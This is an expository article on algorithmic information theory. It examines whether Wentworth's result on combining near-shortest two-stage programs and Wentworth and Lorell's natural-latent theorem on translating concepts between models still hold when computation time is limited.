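# Whether guarantees about combining and translating models survive limits on computation time

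## What does it mean to combine or translate two models of the same data?

Algorithmic information theory measures the information in an individual object, such as a text or a table of measurements, by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. In this setting, a model of some data is a program that reproduces the data exactly. Shorter models are better, because a program can be much shorter than its output only if it uses some regularity in that output. A best compressor is a model whose length is within a small error of the shortest possible.

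That definition leaves open how a best compressor works inside. For example, two programs can print a file of the first million square numbers. One counts n from one to a million and multiplies each n by itself. The other keeps a running total and adds the next odd number each time (1, then 3, then 5), which also gives 1, 4, 9 and so on. The programs compute the same numbers in different ways, and their lengths differ by perhaps a dozen characters.

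John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents and how they model the world), gives a more ambitious example in the discussion under his post *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs*. One program might model a human being by simulating the whole person at the level of quantum fields. Another might use beliefs and preferences, including inconsistent ones, and a capacity for planning that often fails. Wentworth supposes that both approaches yield nearly shortest programs for our observations of the person. This is a large assumption, because nobody has written either program, and the one built on beliefs would need extra bits for every twitch and stammer that beliefs fail to predict. Still, people in the field care about pairs like this, in which two models of the same thing are about equally short but have nothing obviously in common.

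Wentworth's own result is that, for such a pair, a third program about as short as either can use the internal parts of both. A second result, by Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell, gives conditions under which the concepts in one model are a function of the concepts in the other. Both results assume unlimited computation.

### Measuring the length of a model

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, or K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, describes it roughly as the compressed size of x, though the theory has no compression algorithm, only a decompression algorithm that turns short descriptions back into strings. Most strings have no short description. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−7) programs shorter than n − 7 bits, so fewer than one string in a hundred can be shortened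 by more than seven bits. A long sequence of coin flips therefore almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input. Shen compares this to sending x to a friend in as few bits as possible. If she already has a similar string y, such as last week's draft of a contract, the message can be shorter because it needs to contain only the changes.

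Both quantities depend on the programming language, but this is only a mild flaw, for the same reason that self-extracting archives work. If the friend may not have the right decompression program, the sender can put that program at the front of the file. Similarly, any program in language V becomes a program in language U when an interpreter for V, written in U, is put in front of it. If the interpreter is 100,000 bits long, describing any string in U takes at most 100,000 more bits than in V. The same holds in the other direction with some other constant, and neither constant depends on the string. The difference hardly matters for a billion bits of data, but it can be far larger than tiny programs like the two that print squares, so claiming that one of them is "really" shorter means very little.

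### The chain rule

The central fact about K concerns pairs. In symbols,

K(x,y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to a logarithmic error.

The shortest description of two strings x and y together is about as long as the shortest description of x plus the shortest description of y for someone who already has x. Bauwens, Gács and colleagues (2020), in *Inequalities for space-bounded Kolmogorov complexity*, call this the Kolmogorov–Levin theorem and give the error as proportional to log K(x,y). Part of that error comes from marking where one description stops and the next begins.

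Suppose x is a record of 1,000 coin flips and y is the first 300 of them. Then K(x) is about 1,000 bits. Given x, describing y takes only the instruction to stop after 300 flips, which is about nine bits and within the logarithmic error, so the total is about 1,000. In the other order, K(y) is about 300 bits and describing the rest of x given y takes about 700, so the total is again about 1,000.

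The order makes no difference, which is why the theorem is also called symmetry of information. *Information Distance in Multiples* (2009) defines the information about x in y as K(x) − K(x|y). In the example, that is 1,000 − 700, or 300 bits. The information about y in x is 300 − 0, also 300 bits. One half of the chain rule is easy to prove because we can join two programs end to end. The proof of the other half uses exhaustive search, which matters a great deal when computation time is limited.

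### Models in two stages

Wentworth's result applies to models with a little internal structure. A two-stage model consists of a program that generates some intermediate string, S₁, and a further program that takes S₁ as input and generates the data, D. The intermediate string might be a library of routines. In the case of the human, the quantum-field model first generates a physics engine and then uses it to produce the observations, while the other model first generates a library for modelling agents, S₂, and uses that. For a two-stage model to be a best compressor, its two lengths have to add up to no more than the data requires:

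K(S₁) + K(D|S₁) ≈ K(D),

where ≈ ignores logarithmic terms. If the observations compress to 10 million bits and the physics library takes 1 million, the program that uses the library has 9 million left. There is no room for waste. A library that also contained a million bits of irrelevant noise would push the total to 11 million, and the model would no longer be a best compressor.

Wentworth acknowledges that using two stages is a simplification. Good compressions of real data would probably begin by defining languages or libraries that many later components share, so the components would not be self-contained in the way the equation requires.

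### Combining and translating

Combining two models means building a single near-shortest program that generates the intermediate strings of both and then generates the data from them. The length requirement matters because simply joining two 10-million-bit programs gives a 20-million-bit program, which no longer compresses the data well. The combined program has to satisfy K(S₁,S₂) + K(D|S₁,S₂) ≈ K(D), so it must be about as long as each original program.

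Suppose two clerks each write down a year of train departures as briefly as they can. One starts with a weekly pattern, the other with a rule that every arriving train leaves after twenty minutes, and each record takes ten pages. A combined record would begin with both the pattern and the rule, use both to describe the departures, and still fit on ten pages.

Translation computes an internal variable of one model from an internal variable of the other, without producing a new model. For example, if two people log the temperature in a greenhouse, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit, we can calculate either log from the other. If one of them instead wrote only "cold", "mild" or "hot", we could still translate the degrees into words, given the cut-off points, but we could not recover the degrees from the words.

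Models that combine well don't necessarily translate well. Suppose the physics library and the agent library each take 1 million bits and are independent, meaning that having one doesn't shorten the description of the other. Wentworth's result then gives a combined program with 1 million bits for each library and 8 million for the rest. But neither library helps translate into the other, because K(S₁|S₂) is still about 1 million bits. If S₂ is instead just S₁ in a different notation, translation is perfect, but combining the two gains nothing.

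The formal result about translation also starts from a different kind of model, a probability distribution rather than a program that prints one exact string. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models make identical predictions about what they can observe but explain the observations each with its own hidden variables, or latents. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, for any latent Bob might use that accounts for the dependence between the observations. The answer involves natural latents, a special class that a later section defines.

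### Why anyone wants a guarantee

Behind both results is an older worry that theories can agree on everything observable and still differ underneath. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that they can, and in 1975 he wrote of "alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, he simply announces this claim. For programs, the two ways of printing squares are already an example. It is harder to tell whether many different models remain for data as rich as the world when each must be close to the shortest possible length, and if they do, whether those models are related to one another at all.

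Translation looks more feasible in practice than Quine's point might suggest. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they did not already divide up the world much as the adults around them do. Neural networks appear to contain representations of concepts that people can recognise, and engineers have had some success attaching parts of one network to another. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that concepts largely converge by default.

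But a default can fail without warning, and they want to know what would rule that out. A scientist might like assurance that the concepts in a current theory will carry over into its replacement, as Newtonian gravity survives as a limiting case of general relativity. People who work on AI would like the same assurance about human concepts and the internal concepts of an AI system. Combining models offers a different kind of help. Wentworth hopes that if a human and an alien each had a near-best model of some domain, and the models had nothing in common internally, someone could construct a third model, hardly any longer than theirs, in which both would find their own concepts.

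### What a limit on time changes

None of the definitions so far mentions running time. Shen explicitly allows the decompression algorithm to run for any length of time, and short programs can run for a very long time. In June 2025 a pseudonymous member of the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online group that searches for the longest-running simple programs, found a record-breaking Turing machine (a bare mathematical model of a computer). Its six rules take up 36 letters and digits on bbchallenge's *BB(6)* (2026) page. According to Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025), it halts only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps.

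That notation stands for a tower of exponents, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. A tower of five twos already has nearly 20,000 digits. The height of the tower here equals the value of another tower, 65,536 twos high. A computer that had made a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have made fewer than 10^36 steps by now.

A program that runs this machine to the end and then prints something is still short, so it counts toward K like any other. In the last paragraph of his 1965 paper on complexity, which Bauwens and colleagues quote, Andrei Kolmogorov already observed that some objects have very short programs but take an enormous time to reconstruct, and he proposed a remedy. Let K^t(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. As t grows, K^t(x) never increases, and it eventually reaches K(x). Bauwens and colleagues point out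 that if the short program for a string takes a huge time to run, then in practice the string may as well be incompressible.

K^t limits the time to decompress but not the time to find the compression. The two are easy to confuse, and Kolmogorov's translator seems to have done so. Bauwens and colleagues point out that the English version of that paragraph is about the difficulty of preparing a program, while the Russian is about the difficulty of running one.

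Cryptography suggests that a short, fast program for producing some data can exist and still be very hard to find. A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks like coin flips. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the output of a strong generator looks random to any reasonably fast observer who lacks the seed. If the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million, K^t of the output is tiny even for a modest t, because the seed and the generator reproduce it quickly. Someone who has only the output and tries seeds one after another has about 10^77 to try. Cryptographers conjecture that for good generators, no other method can find the seed quickly either.

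A program can also search during decompression. One commenter on Wentworth's post asked how much computation the combined program may use, and in particular whether it may generate the data from one intermediate string and then try every candidate for the other until one fits. It may if time is unlimited, but under K^t the time spent on each candidate counts toward the limit t.

A time limit therefore raises two questions. Are the models that compress best without a limit still the best under one? And do the proofs about combining and translating models still work when the programs they rely on have to finish in time?

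## Why can two best compressors be combined when time is unlimited?

Wentworth's argument for combining two models takes only a few lines and relies almost entirely on the chain rule. Only one half of the chain rule needs an exhaustive search, so it matters which half each line uses. The post containing the argument, *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs*, probably dates from 2026. It mentions an idea from an earlier post, *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, but does not appear in that post's list of later posts linking to it, which runs to December 2025.

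### The easy and hard sides of the chain rule

The chain rule K(x,y) ≈ K(x) + K(y|x) consists of two inequalities. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, calls them the easy side and the hard side. The easy side is

K(x,y) ≤ K(x) + K(y|x) + a logarithmic term.

It holds because we can run a program for x and then one that turns x into y.

The hard side is the reverse:

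K(x) + K(y|x) ≤ K(x,y) + a logarithmic term.

Here we want to replace a short program for the pair (x, y) with a two-part program that isn't noticeably longer, where one part prints x and the other turns x into y. It isn't obvious that this is always possible, because the shortest program for the pair might produce y first and calculate x from it.

For example, let y be a record of 1,000 coin flips and let x be a 400-bit hash of that record. A hash is a short, scrambled summary of a file, like those websites publish so that people can check a download. The obvious program for the pair contains the 1,000 flips and calculates the hash from them, so it is about 1,000 bits long, ignoring the fixed number of bits needed to describe the hash function. According to the hard side, another program of about the same length starts with the hash, which takes 400 bits, and describes the flips in the remaining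 600.

A program can recover a 1000-bit record from its 400-bit hash and a 600-bit number, even though a good hash appears to reveal nothing useful about the record. There are 2^1000 possible records and only 2^400 possible hashes, so about 2^600 records share each hash. The program can go through all 2^1000 records in order, keep those with the right hash, and print the one at the position given by the 600-bit number. No computer could ever finish this, but running time doesn't affect Kolmogorov complexity.

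The general proof of the hard direction uses a similar search. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) calls the theorem "a hard result" and credits Kolmogorov and Levin, who found it independently around 1967.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that no proof can eliminate the logarithmic terms as long as the second program receives only x. Bédard gives a version in which the error is only a constant, but the second program also receives the number K(x), and all programs have to mark their own ends. For ten million bits of data the logarithm is about 23, so a few such terms hardly matter. For 1,000 bits it is about 10, and the small examples below use round numbers that ignore it.

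### From two models to one

Wentworth's premises are that two two-stage models of the data D are both best compressors:

K(S₁) + K(D|S₁) ≈ K(D)

K(S₂) + K(D|S₂) ≈ K(D)

He first shows that each intermediate string is cheap to describe for someone who already has the data. The first model computes S₁ on its way to D, so it can print both at almost no extra cost. This uses the easy side and gives K(D,S₁) ≈ K(D). Now describe the same pair in the other order, with the data first. The chain rule gives K(D) + K(S₁|D) ≈ K(D,S₁). The pair costs only about K(D) in total, so nothing is left for the second term:

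K(S₁|D) ≈ 0, and in the same way K(S₂|D) ≈ 0.

Describing the data first is the first step in the argument that needs the hard side. The model contains instructions for getting from S₁ to D, but none for getting from D back to S₁.

A counting argument shows why a short program can still recover S₁ from D. Suppose K(D) is 1,000 bits, and call a string a partner of D if some program of at most 1,000 bits prints D and that string together. S₁ is a partner of D, give or take the logarithmic terms. There are fewer than 2^1001 programs of at most 1,000 bits, so fewer than 2^951 strings can have at least 2^50 partners each. If D were one of those strings, we could describe it by its position in a list of them, which would take about 951 bits plus a few more to specify the list. But D needs 1,000 bits, so it must have far fewer partners, and a short number is enough to identify S₁ among them.

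The program that recovers S₁ from D therefore runs every program of up to 1,000 bits, notes each new string that one of them prints together with D, and stops when it reaches S₁. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* sketches a similar program that recovers the shortest program for a string from the string. That program stores the length of the shortest program and a number k, runs all programs of that length, and returns the kth one to halt with the string as its output. There are about 10^301 programs of exactly 1,000 bits. Some never halt, so the search has to run them side by side, a few steps at a time.

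The next line needs only the easy side. Take a shortest program for D, and append the short program that recovers S₁ from D and the short program that recovers S₂ from D. The result prints all three strings:

K(D,S₁,S₂) ≈ K(D).

This still isn't what Wentworth wants, because the program prints the data first and the intermediate strings afterwards. He wants the intermediate strings first, with the data generated from them. Reversing the order takes the hard side a second time:

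K(S₁,S₂) + K(D|S₁,S₂) ≈ K(D,S₁,S₂) ≈ K(D).

So there is a near-shortest program that generates S₁ and S₂ and then generates the data from both.

The same steps work for models that are somewhat too long. If the first model is ε₁ bits longer than K(D) and the second is ε₂ bits longer, then K(S₁|D) is at most about ε₁ and K(S₂|D) is at most about ε₂. The combined program is at most about ε₁ + ε₂ bits longer than K(D), again ignoring logarithmic terms. Two models that are each 1 percent too long may give a combined model that is 2 percent too long.

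### How long is the last stage?

Suppose K(D) is 1,000 bits, K(S₁) is 300 and K(S₂) is 400. The first model then needs 700 more bits to produce the data from S₁, and the second needs 600 more from S₂. The number of bits the combined program needs for its last stage depends on how much information S₁ and S₂ share. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the information shared by two strings as K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), the number of bits saved by describing them together.

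As a toy example, consider a record of 1,000 coin flips. Let S₁ be flips 1 to 300 and S₂ be flips 601 to 1,000. They don't overlap, so describing both takes 700 bits, and the last stage has to supply only the 300 flips in the middle. Now let S₂ be flips 201 to 600. The two strings share 100 flips and together cover 600, so the last stage has to supply the other 400. If S₂ is flips 1 to 400, it contains all of S₁.

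| Bits shared by S₁ and S₂ | Bits to generate both | Bits to get from both to D | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 300 | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

With 300 shared bits, the last stage is as long as in the second model alone, and combining the models has gained nothing.

Sharing nothing also lets the combined program reuse two programs unchanged: the first model's 300-bit program for generating S₁ and the second model's 400-bit program for generating S₂. Wentworth points out that the new program shares structure directly with the two originals and could even interoperate with them. However, its 300-bit last stage is new and replaces the originals' 700-bit and 600-bit last stages. If S₁ is a physics library, the first model's last stage is all the code that applied the physics to this particular person, and the argument doesn't preserve any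 of that code.

If S₁ and S₂ share 100 bits, running both original generators would take 700 bits, though 600 are enough. A near-shortest program could keep the generator of S₁ and replace the other with a 300-bit program that uses S₁ to produce S₂, or it could keep the generator of S₂ and use S₂ to produce S₁. Two models of the same data are probably rarely completely independent, if only because both are likely to contain some arithmetic. But if each library takes a million bits, an overlap of a few thousand makes little difference.

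### Does the combined program really use both models?

Several commenters under the post suspected that the result is less interesting than it looks. One compared it to driving from San Francisco to Seattle with the keys to two cars. Either car would do, and the second key weighs almost nothing, but you only drive one car. Another commenter said similarly that the program could generate S₁ and S₂, throw S₂ away and produce the data from S₁ alone.

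A program that ignores S₂ needs K(S₁,S₂) + K(D|S₁) bits, which by the chain rule is K(S₂|S₁) bits more than K(D). In the independent example this comes to 300 + 400 + 700 = 1,400 bits, 40 percent more than K(D), so the program is no longer a best compressor. One reply in the thread makes this argument for independent strings. Another overestimates the program's length, saying it would be more than twice as long as either original.

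The objection holds when K(S₂|S₁) is close to zero, either because S₂ is tiny or because it follows from S₁. The comparison with car keys assumes that the intermediate strings are tiny. Someone pointed out in reply, and the commenter accepted, that the premises don't require this, and that either string could be a third as long as the data or nearly as long as all of it.

The argument only adds up small errors, so it does not count a program twice as long as the original as near-shortest. The commenter who proposed throwing S₂ away objected that it should, because if K(A) ≈ 0 implies 2K(A) ≈ 0, then Wentworth seems to allow multiplying lengths by a constant. That implication holds because twice a logarithmic term is still logarithmic, but doubling a program of ten million bits adds ten million bits.

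A commenter who had worked through the proof of the chain rule raised a more serious objection. One near-shortest program generates the data from S₁, keeps S₁, and then finds S₂ by enumerating programs. It prints all the right strings but doesn't use S₂ to generate the data. The commenter suspected that for some data, all near-shortest programs might be of this form. Wentworth's last line does turn such a program into one that starts with S₁ and S₂. However, the hard side of the chain rule makes this conversion by another search, so the new last stage may not use the two strings in any way that the original models did.

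Let D again be 1,000 coin flips, let S₁ be the first 300 of them, and let S₂ be the 400-bit hash of the whole record. A model that starts with the hash and finishes with a 600-bit position is 1,000 bits long, so it counts as a best compressor. In the combined program, the last stage searches the roughly 2^300 records that begin with the right 300 flips and have the right hash, and a 300-bit number identifies the one to print. The total is 300 + 400 + 300, or 1,000 bits. The program needs the hash, because without it the last stage would take 700 bits. But it uses the hash only to reject wrong candidates, which is no reason to call the hash a concept or to say that the program understands coin flips in two ways.

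Wentworth's premise doesn't exclude such cases. By the chain rule, K(S) + K(D|S) exceeds K(D) by K(S|D) bits. An intermediate string therefore satisfies the premise whenever a short program can compute it from the data, however long that program takes to run. The hash and a list of every tenth flip both qualify, as a well-designed library might. The conclusion is only that if short programs can compute S₁ and S₂ from the data, then a near-shortest program for the data can start with both.

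This objection is valid, though the theorem is still correct. Wentworth hopes for a new model to which both original models would be intelligible, and program lengths alone can't guarantee that. The independent case comes closest to guaranteeing it, because the combined program at least contains the original generators.

The commenter's question about how much computation the combined program may use also remains. The commenter had in mind a program that tries every candidate for S₂ until one yields the data. That program must contain the first model's generator and the last stages of both models, so in the example it takes 300 + 700 + 600, or 1,600 bits. The commenter calculated this too and dropped the idea. The method in the proof of the chain rule uses fewer bits because it identifies S₂ by a short number instead of testing candidates with the second model's code. But it still goes through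 every program up to a given length, and the theorem puts no limit on the combined program's running time, even when both original models are fast. With a time limit, the chain rule may not hold, and Kabanets and Kolokolova (2026) treat it as a hypothesis whose truth depends on open questions in complexity theory.

When more than two models are combined, the lengths of the intermediate strings don't make the program too long, because each independent string shortens the last stage by as much as it adds. Another commenter had asked whether enough strings, even small ones, could make it too long, so that no single abstraction would be the most natural one. The number of independent strings is also limited. If the data compress to 1,000 bits, at most three strings of 300 bits can be independent of one another, and any others must overlap with them.

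The errors add up, however. Suppose the data compress to ten million bits and we have 100 models, each 10,000 bits longer than necessary. Each model is only 0.1 percent too long, but the argument guarantees only that the combined program is at most a million bits, or 10 percent, too long. The actual excess could be smaller if the models waste bits in similar ways. The problem is negligible for two good models, but the guarantee may be of little use for a large collection of rough ones.

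### Models that share a language between their parts

Wentworth himself calls the result "kind of toy", because the parts of a real compressor would probably share languages and libraries and so could not work on their own.

Suppose a 1,000-bit program uses 200 bits to define a small language, 200 bits for a physics engine written in that language, and 600 bits for code in the same language that applies the engine to the data. A standalone generator for the engine must include the language, so it takes 400 bits. If the engine's output doesn't reveal the language, the last stage has to define it again and takes 800 bits. The total is then 1,200 bits, so the premise fails even though the original program was as short as possible.

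We can avoid this problem by counting the language and the engine together as the intermediate string. The first stage then takes 400 bits and the last stage 600, so the premise holds again and the argument works. But in a program with hundreds of parts that all depend on one another's definitions, this single string would have to contain most of the program. The theorem would show that two such strings fit into one near-shortest program, but not that any particular part of one model could work with a part of the other. If both models use the same language, we can treat it as given and measure every length relative to it, and the argument still works, but a human and an alien probably couldn't count on sharing one.

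Wentworth hopes that a few basic techniques, used together, could handle more complicated programs. One example he gives is Solomonoff natural latents, a version of natural latents that *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* defines in terms of program length.

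## When is one model's concept guaranteed to be a function of another's?

Models that combine well may still not translate, so translation needs its own theorem, which Wentworth and Lorell prove. Their agents, Alice and Bob, assign exactly the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the boundary between them. Alice wants a condition on her latent that makes it a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

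### Mediators and redundant latents

A mediator is a latent that makes X₁ and X₂ independent once we know its value. For example, early rolls of a die that may be loaded help to predict later ones, because a die that keeps landing on six will probably do so again. But if we already know exactly how the die is loaded, the early rolls don't improve our predictions, so the bias is a mediator. Wentworth and Lorell require both agents' latents to be mediators, so each model must account for all of the dependence between the observables.

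A latent is redundant if we can work it out from any single observable. If we cut a photograph of a bicycle into patches and each patch shows some of the frame, the colour of the bicycle is redundant. The colour isn't a mediator, because neighbouring patches also share the lighting and the angle of the tubes. The die's bias is a mediator but isn't redundant, because a single roll reveals very little about it.

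A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. The temperature is redundant because we can measure it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas. It is a mediator because, once we know it, knowing how the molecules in one chunk move doesn't help us predict anything about a distant chunk. Chaotic collisions have removed any other correlation between the chunks.

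### Why a mediator determines every redundant latent

Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent over the same observables. The central theorem is that Λ′ must be a function of Λ.

Since Λ′ is redundant, we can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two answers always agree. X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the two answers are too. If Λ′ could still be red or blue with equal probability once Λ was fixed, the answers would disagree half the time. Independent answers can always agree only if just one answer is possible, so each value of Λ goes with a single value of Λ′.

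A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other, so they differ only in how they label their values.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent is guaranteed to determine it, because a natural latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator by assumption. The argument relies on Alice and Bob agreeing about the observables, which ensures that the two ways of calculating Alice's latent, from X₁ and from X₂, also match under Bob's probabilities.

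### Why only natural latents carry the guarantee

The converse is also true, because Bob can use a very simple latent. Suppose two inaccurate thermometers hang in a greenhouse. Alice explains their similar readings by the true temperature. Bob treats the second reading as the first reading, X₁, plus some noise, so his latent is X₁. This is a good mediator, since nothing can tell us more about X₁ once we have it. But because the thermometers are inaccurate, Alice can't recover the true temperature from Bob's latent, even though they make identical predictions.

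Bob could have used X₂ instead. For a guarantee to cover every possible Bob, X₁ alone and X₂ alone must each determine Alice's latent, which is the definition of redundancy. The theorem also assumes that her latent is a mediator. Without that assumption, a constant latent would qualify, because a constant is a function of any latent.

This half of the theorem depends on allowing for such Bobs, and Wentworth and Lorell claim it only when there are no further constraints on Bob's model. If Alice knew that Bob looked for underlying causes and never used a raw measurement as his latent, she might be able to count on translating more of her concepts, because the guarantee would no longer have to cover Bobs who do use one.

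### How errors add up

Real latents rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors and measure them in bits of entropy. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average number of bits that someone who knows X still needs in order to learn Y. It is zero when Y is a function of X. The error in mediation is the average number of bits that X₁ still reveals about X₂ once we know Λ, written I(X₁;X₂|Λ). The approximate theorem is

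H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X₁;X₂|Λ) + H(Λ′|X₁) + H(Λ′|X₂).

Wentworth and Lorell prove the bound with diagrams, but we can also prove it by counting bits. Suppose someone knows Λ and then learns X₁. She still lacks at most H(Λ′|X₁) bits of Λ′. The information she gained about Λ′ from X₁ is at most the information she gained about X₂, which is the mediation error, plus her remaining uncertainty about Λ′ if she also learned X₂, which is at most H(Λ′|X₂). Adding these gives the bound.

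In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for a coin is the majority result, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias is an exact mediator. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because someone who sees only the second batch has on average just 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that the majority could go either way. Wentworth and Lorell count this error once for each batch and conclude that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own majority perfectly, so the error needs to be counted only once, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation puts the actual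 error at about 0.04 bits.

A concept with low conditional entropy can be translated correctly with high probability. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the same definitions, leaves this open, but it follows from a standard inequality. The best guess is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits, so someone who knows the bias of Carol's coin and guesses the majority will be wrong at most 2.9 percent of the time (in fact about 1.3 percent). The inequality doesn't help with a large concept. If the conditional entropy is 200 bits, a translation may capture most of a million-bit latent and still never get all of it right.

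The reverse implication fails, and the example below also shows how heavily the theorem depends on Alice and Bob agreeing exactly about the observables. Suppose two archives each hold a random million-bit file. Alice is certain that the files are identical, and her latent is the file. Bob thinks there is a 1 percent chance that they are unrelated. His latent contains the file if they match, and otherwise the word "unrelated". Their disagreement about the data is tiny, since Bob's predictions are only about 0.015 bits worse than Alice's if she is right. By Bob's probabilities, translating his latent into hers works 99 times out of 100, but his latent still leaves an average of 10,000 bits of the first file undetermined, which is 1 percent of a million.

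### When do natural latents exist?

Most pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. But suppose someone drops a marble into one of two sealed boxes and shakes both for an hour. The marble's starting and final positions have only the choice of box in common, so the box is an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that in every exact case, as in this one, the possible values divide into blocks, both observables always fall in the same block, and they are independent within each block.

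Suppose two fair coins land the same way 90 percent of the time. All four combinations can occur, so there is only one block, but the coins aren't independent within it. They share about 0.53 bits of information. A latent that never changes explains none of this, while one that copies a coin explains all of it, but the other coin then leaves 0.47 bits of the latent undetermined. Alice can't do noticeably better than this, so her error is nearly as large as the information the coins share.

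Continuous quantities pose a different problem. A single roll reveals little about a die's bias, but Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating 1,000 rolls as two observables of 500 each. Both halves then give about the same estimate, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be an approximate natural latent. But the exact bias has infinitely many decimal places, which no number of rolls can reveal, so we have to round it. If we round finely, the two halves often give different last digits. If we round coarsely, they give the same rounded value but still share information about the dropped digits. With more rolls, the halves match to more digits, but the zone between matching and differing digits stays about as wide, so the error in bits doesn't shrink towards zero. The same applies to the temperature of a gas.

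Carol's majority result is a single bit, so it avoids disputed digits almost entirely. It isn't a natural latent either, because her two batches share about 3.9 bits of information and the majority accounts for less than one of those bits.

### Latents that contain noise

A looser definition removes the need for rounding. A stochastic natural latent is still a mediator, but we no longer have to be able to work it out from each observable. Instead, once we have either observable, the other must add no information about the latent. The exact bias of Carol's coin nearly qualifies, because a second batch of flips adds only half a bit of information about it. The second batch doubles the data, which shrinks the margin of error by a factor of √2.

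The looser definition weakens the guarantee. If Alice's latent is the marble's box together with a private coin toss, it is a stochastic natural latent, but Bob cannot know how the toss came out. An earlier version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper used the looser definition and guaranteed only that Bob's latent contains everything Alice's latent reveals about the observables. In September 2025 they switched to the stricter, deterministic definition that the previous sections use. They believed that they lost no generality by switching, because they had just announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one also exists, with errors at most nine times as large.

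The proof that Wentworth and Lorell presented in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", contains an error. It turned a stochastic latent into a deterministic one through a series of steps, each of which was supposed to multiply the error by at most a small number. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), by Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, shows that one of these steps can increase the error without limit. Harwood and Gillen still thought the claim was true. In their numerical searches over observables with two or three possible values, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

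In August 2026, after a month of work with language models, Lorell published a new proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Later machine-checked proofs reduced the factor to 96, and another shows that it can't be below 1.948.

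That settles the question in principle, but a factor of 96 is still too large for many uses. The bias of Carol's coin has a total stochastic error of about one bit, half a bit for each batch. The theorem therefore guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, but a constant has an error of only 3.9 bits. The guarantee is more useful for a latent with a stochastic error of a thousandth of a bit, where it limits the deterministic error to less than a tenth of a bit.

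The theorem also has to count all the errors together. Suppose a latent for the two coins that agree 90 percent of the time copies the first coin in one case out of a hundred and is otherwise blank. It explains 1 percent of what the coins share, with a redundancy error of about 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that explained at least as much would have an error of 0.47 bits, about a hundred times larger, and copying the coin more rarely would make this ratio as large as we like.

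The new proof has a practical use, because stochastic natural latents are fairly easy to look for in data. They come as three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. One commenter's example was temperature, a mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples. We can't tell the exact temperature from either the mirror or the skin. But if both change at about the same temperature, we can tell from either one whether the temperature is above or below that point, and this two-valued variable is the deterministic latent. Translation between Alice and Bob never depended on the failed proof, since Wentworth and Lorell's theorem starts from deterministic latents.

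### The version for programs

The probabilistic theorem requires Alice and Bob to share a distribution. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* gives a version for agents who only need access to the same strings. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have produced its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. In the example, one inductor is a customer in a bar and another is the bartender. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those, and the bartender brings another that matches what the customer expected. The puzzle is how a single example was enough for them to agree on a category.

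The data are strings x₁ to xₙ, one for each drink. A string Λ satisfies the mediation condition if Λ, together with a separate remainder for each drink, forms a nearly shortest description of all the drinks together. A string Λ′ satisfies the redundancy condition if, for each drink separately, Λ′ and some remainder form a nearly shortest description of that drink. Suppose each drink's string consists of the same 1,000 random bits followed by 500 random bits of its own. The 1,000 shared bits satisfy both conditions. Adding one drink's own 500 bits to them would violate the redundancy condition, because those bits would be wasted length in a description of any other drink.

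If the descriptions exceed the shortest possible length by at most ε and ε′ bits, the theorem is

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x stands for all the data and O(…) means "at most some constant times". A short program can therefore compute Λ′ from Λ. If both strings satisfy both conditions, short programs run in both directions, and the post calls the two strings approximately isomorphic.

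The post again proves this with diagrams, but for two drinks we can prove it directly with the chain rule. The redundancy condition first gives K(Λ′|x₁) ≈ 0 and K(Λ′|x₂) ≈ 0, by the same step used in Wentworth's argument about combining to recover an intermediate string from the data. That step needs the hard side of the chain rule.

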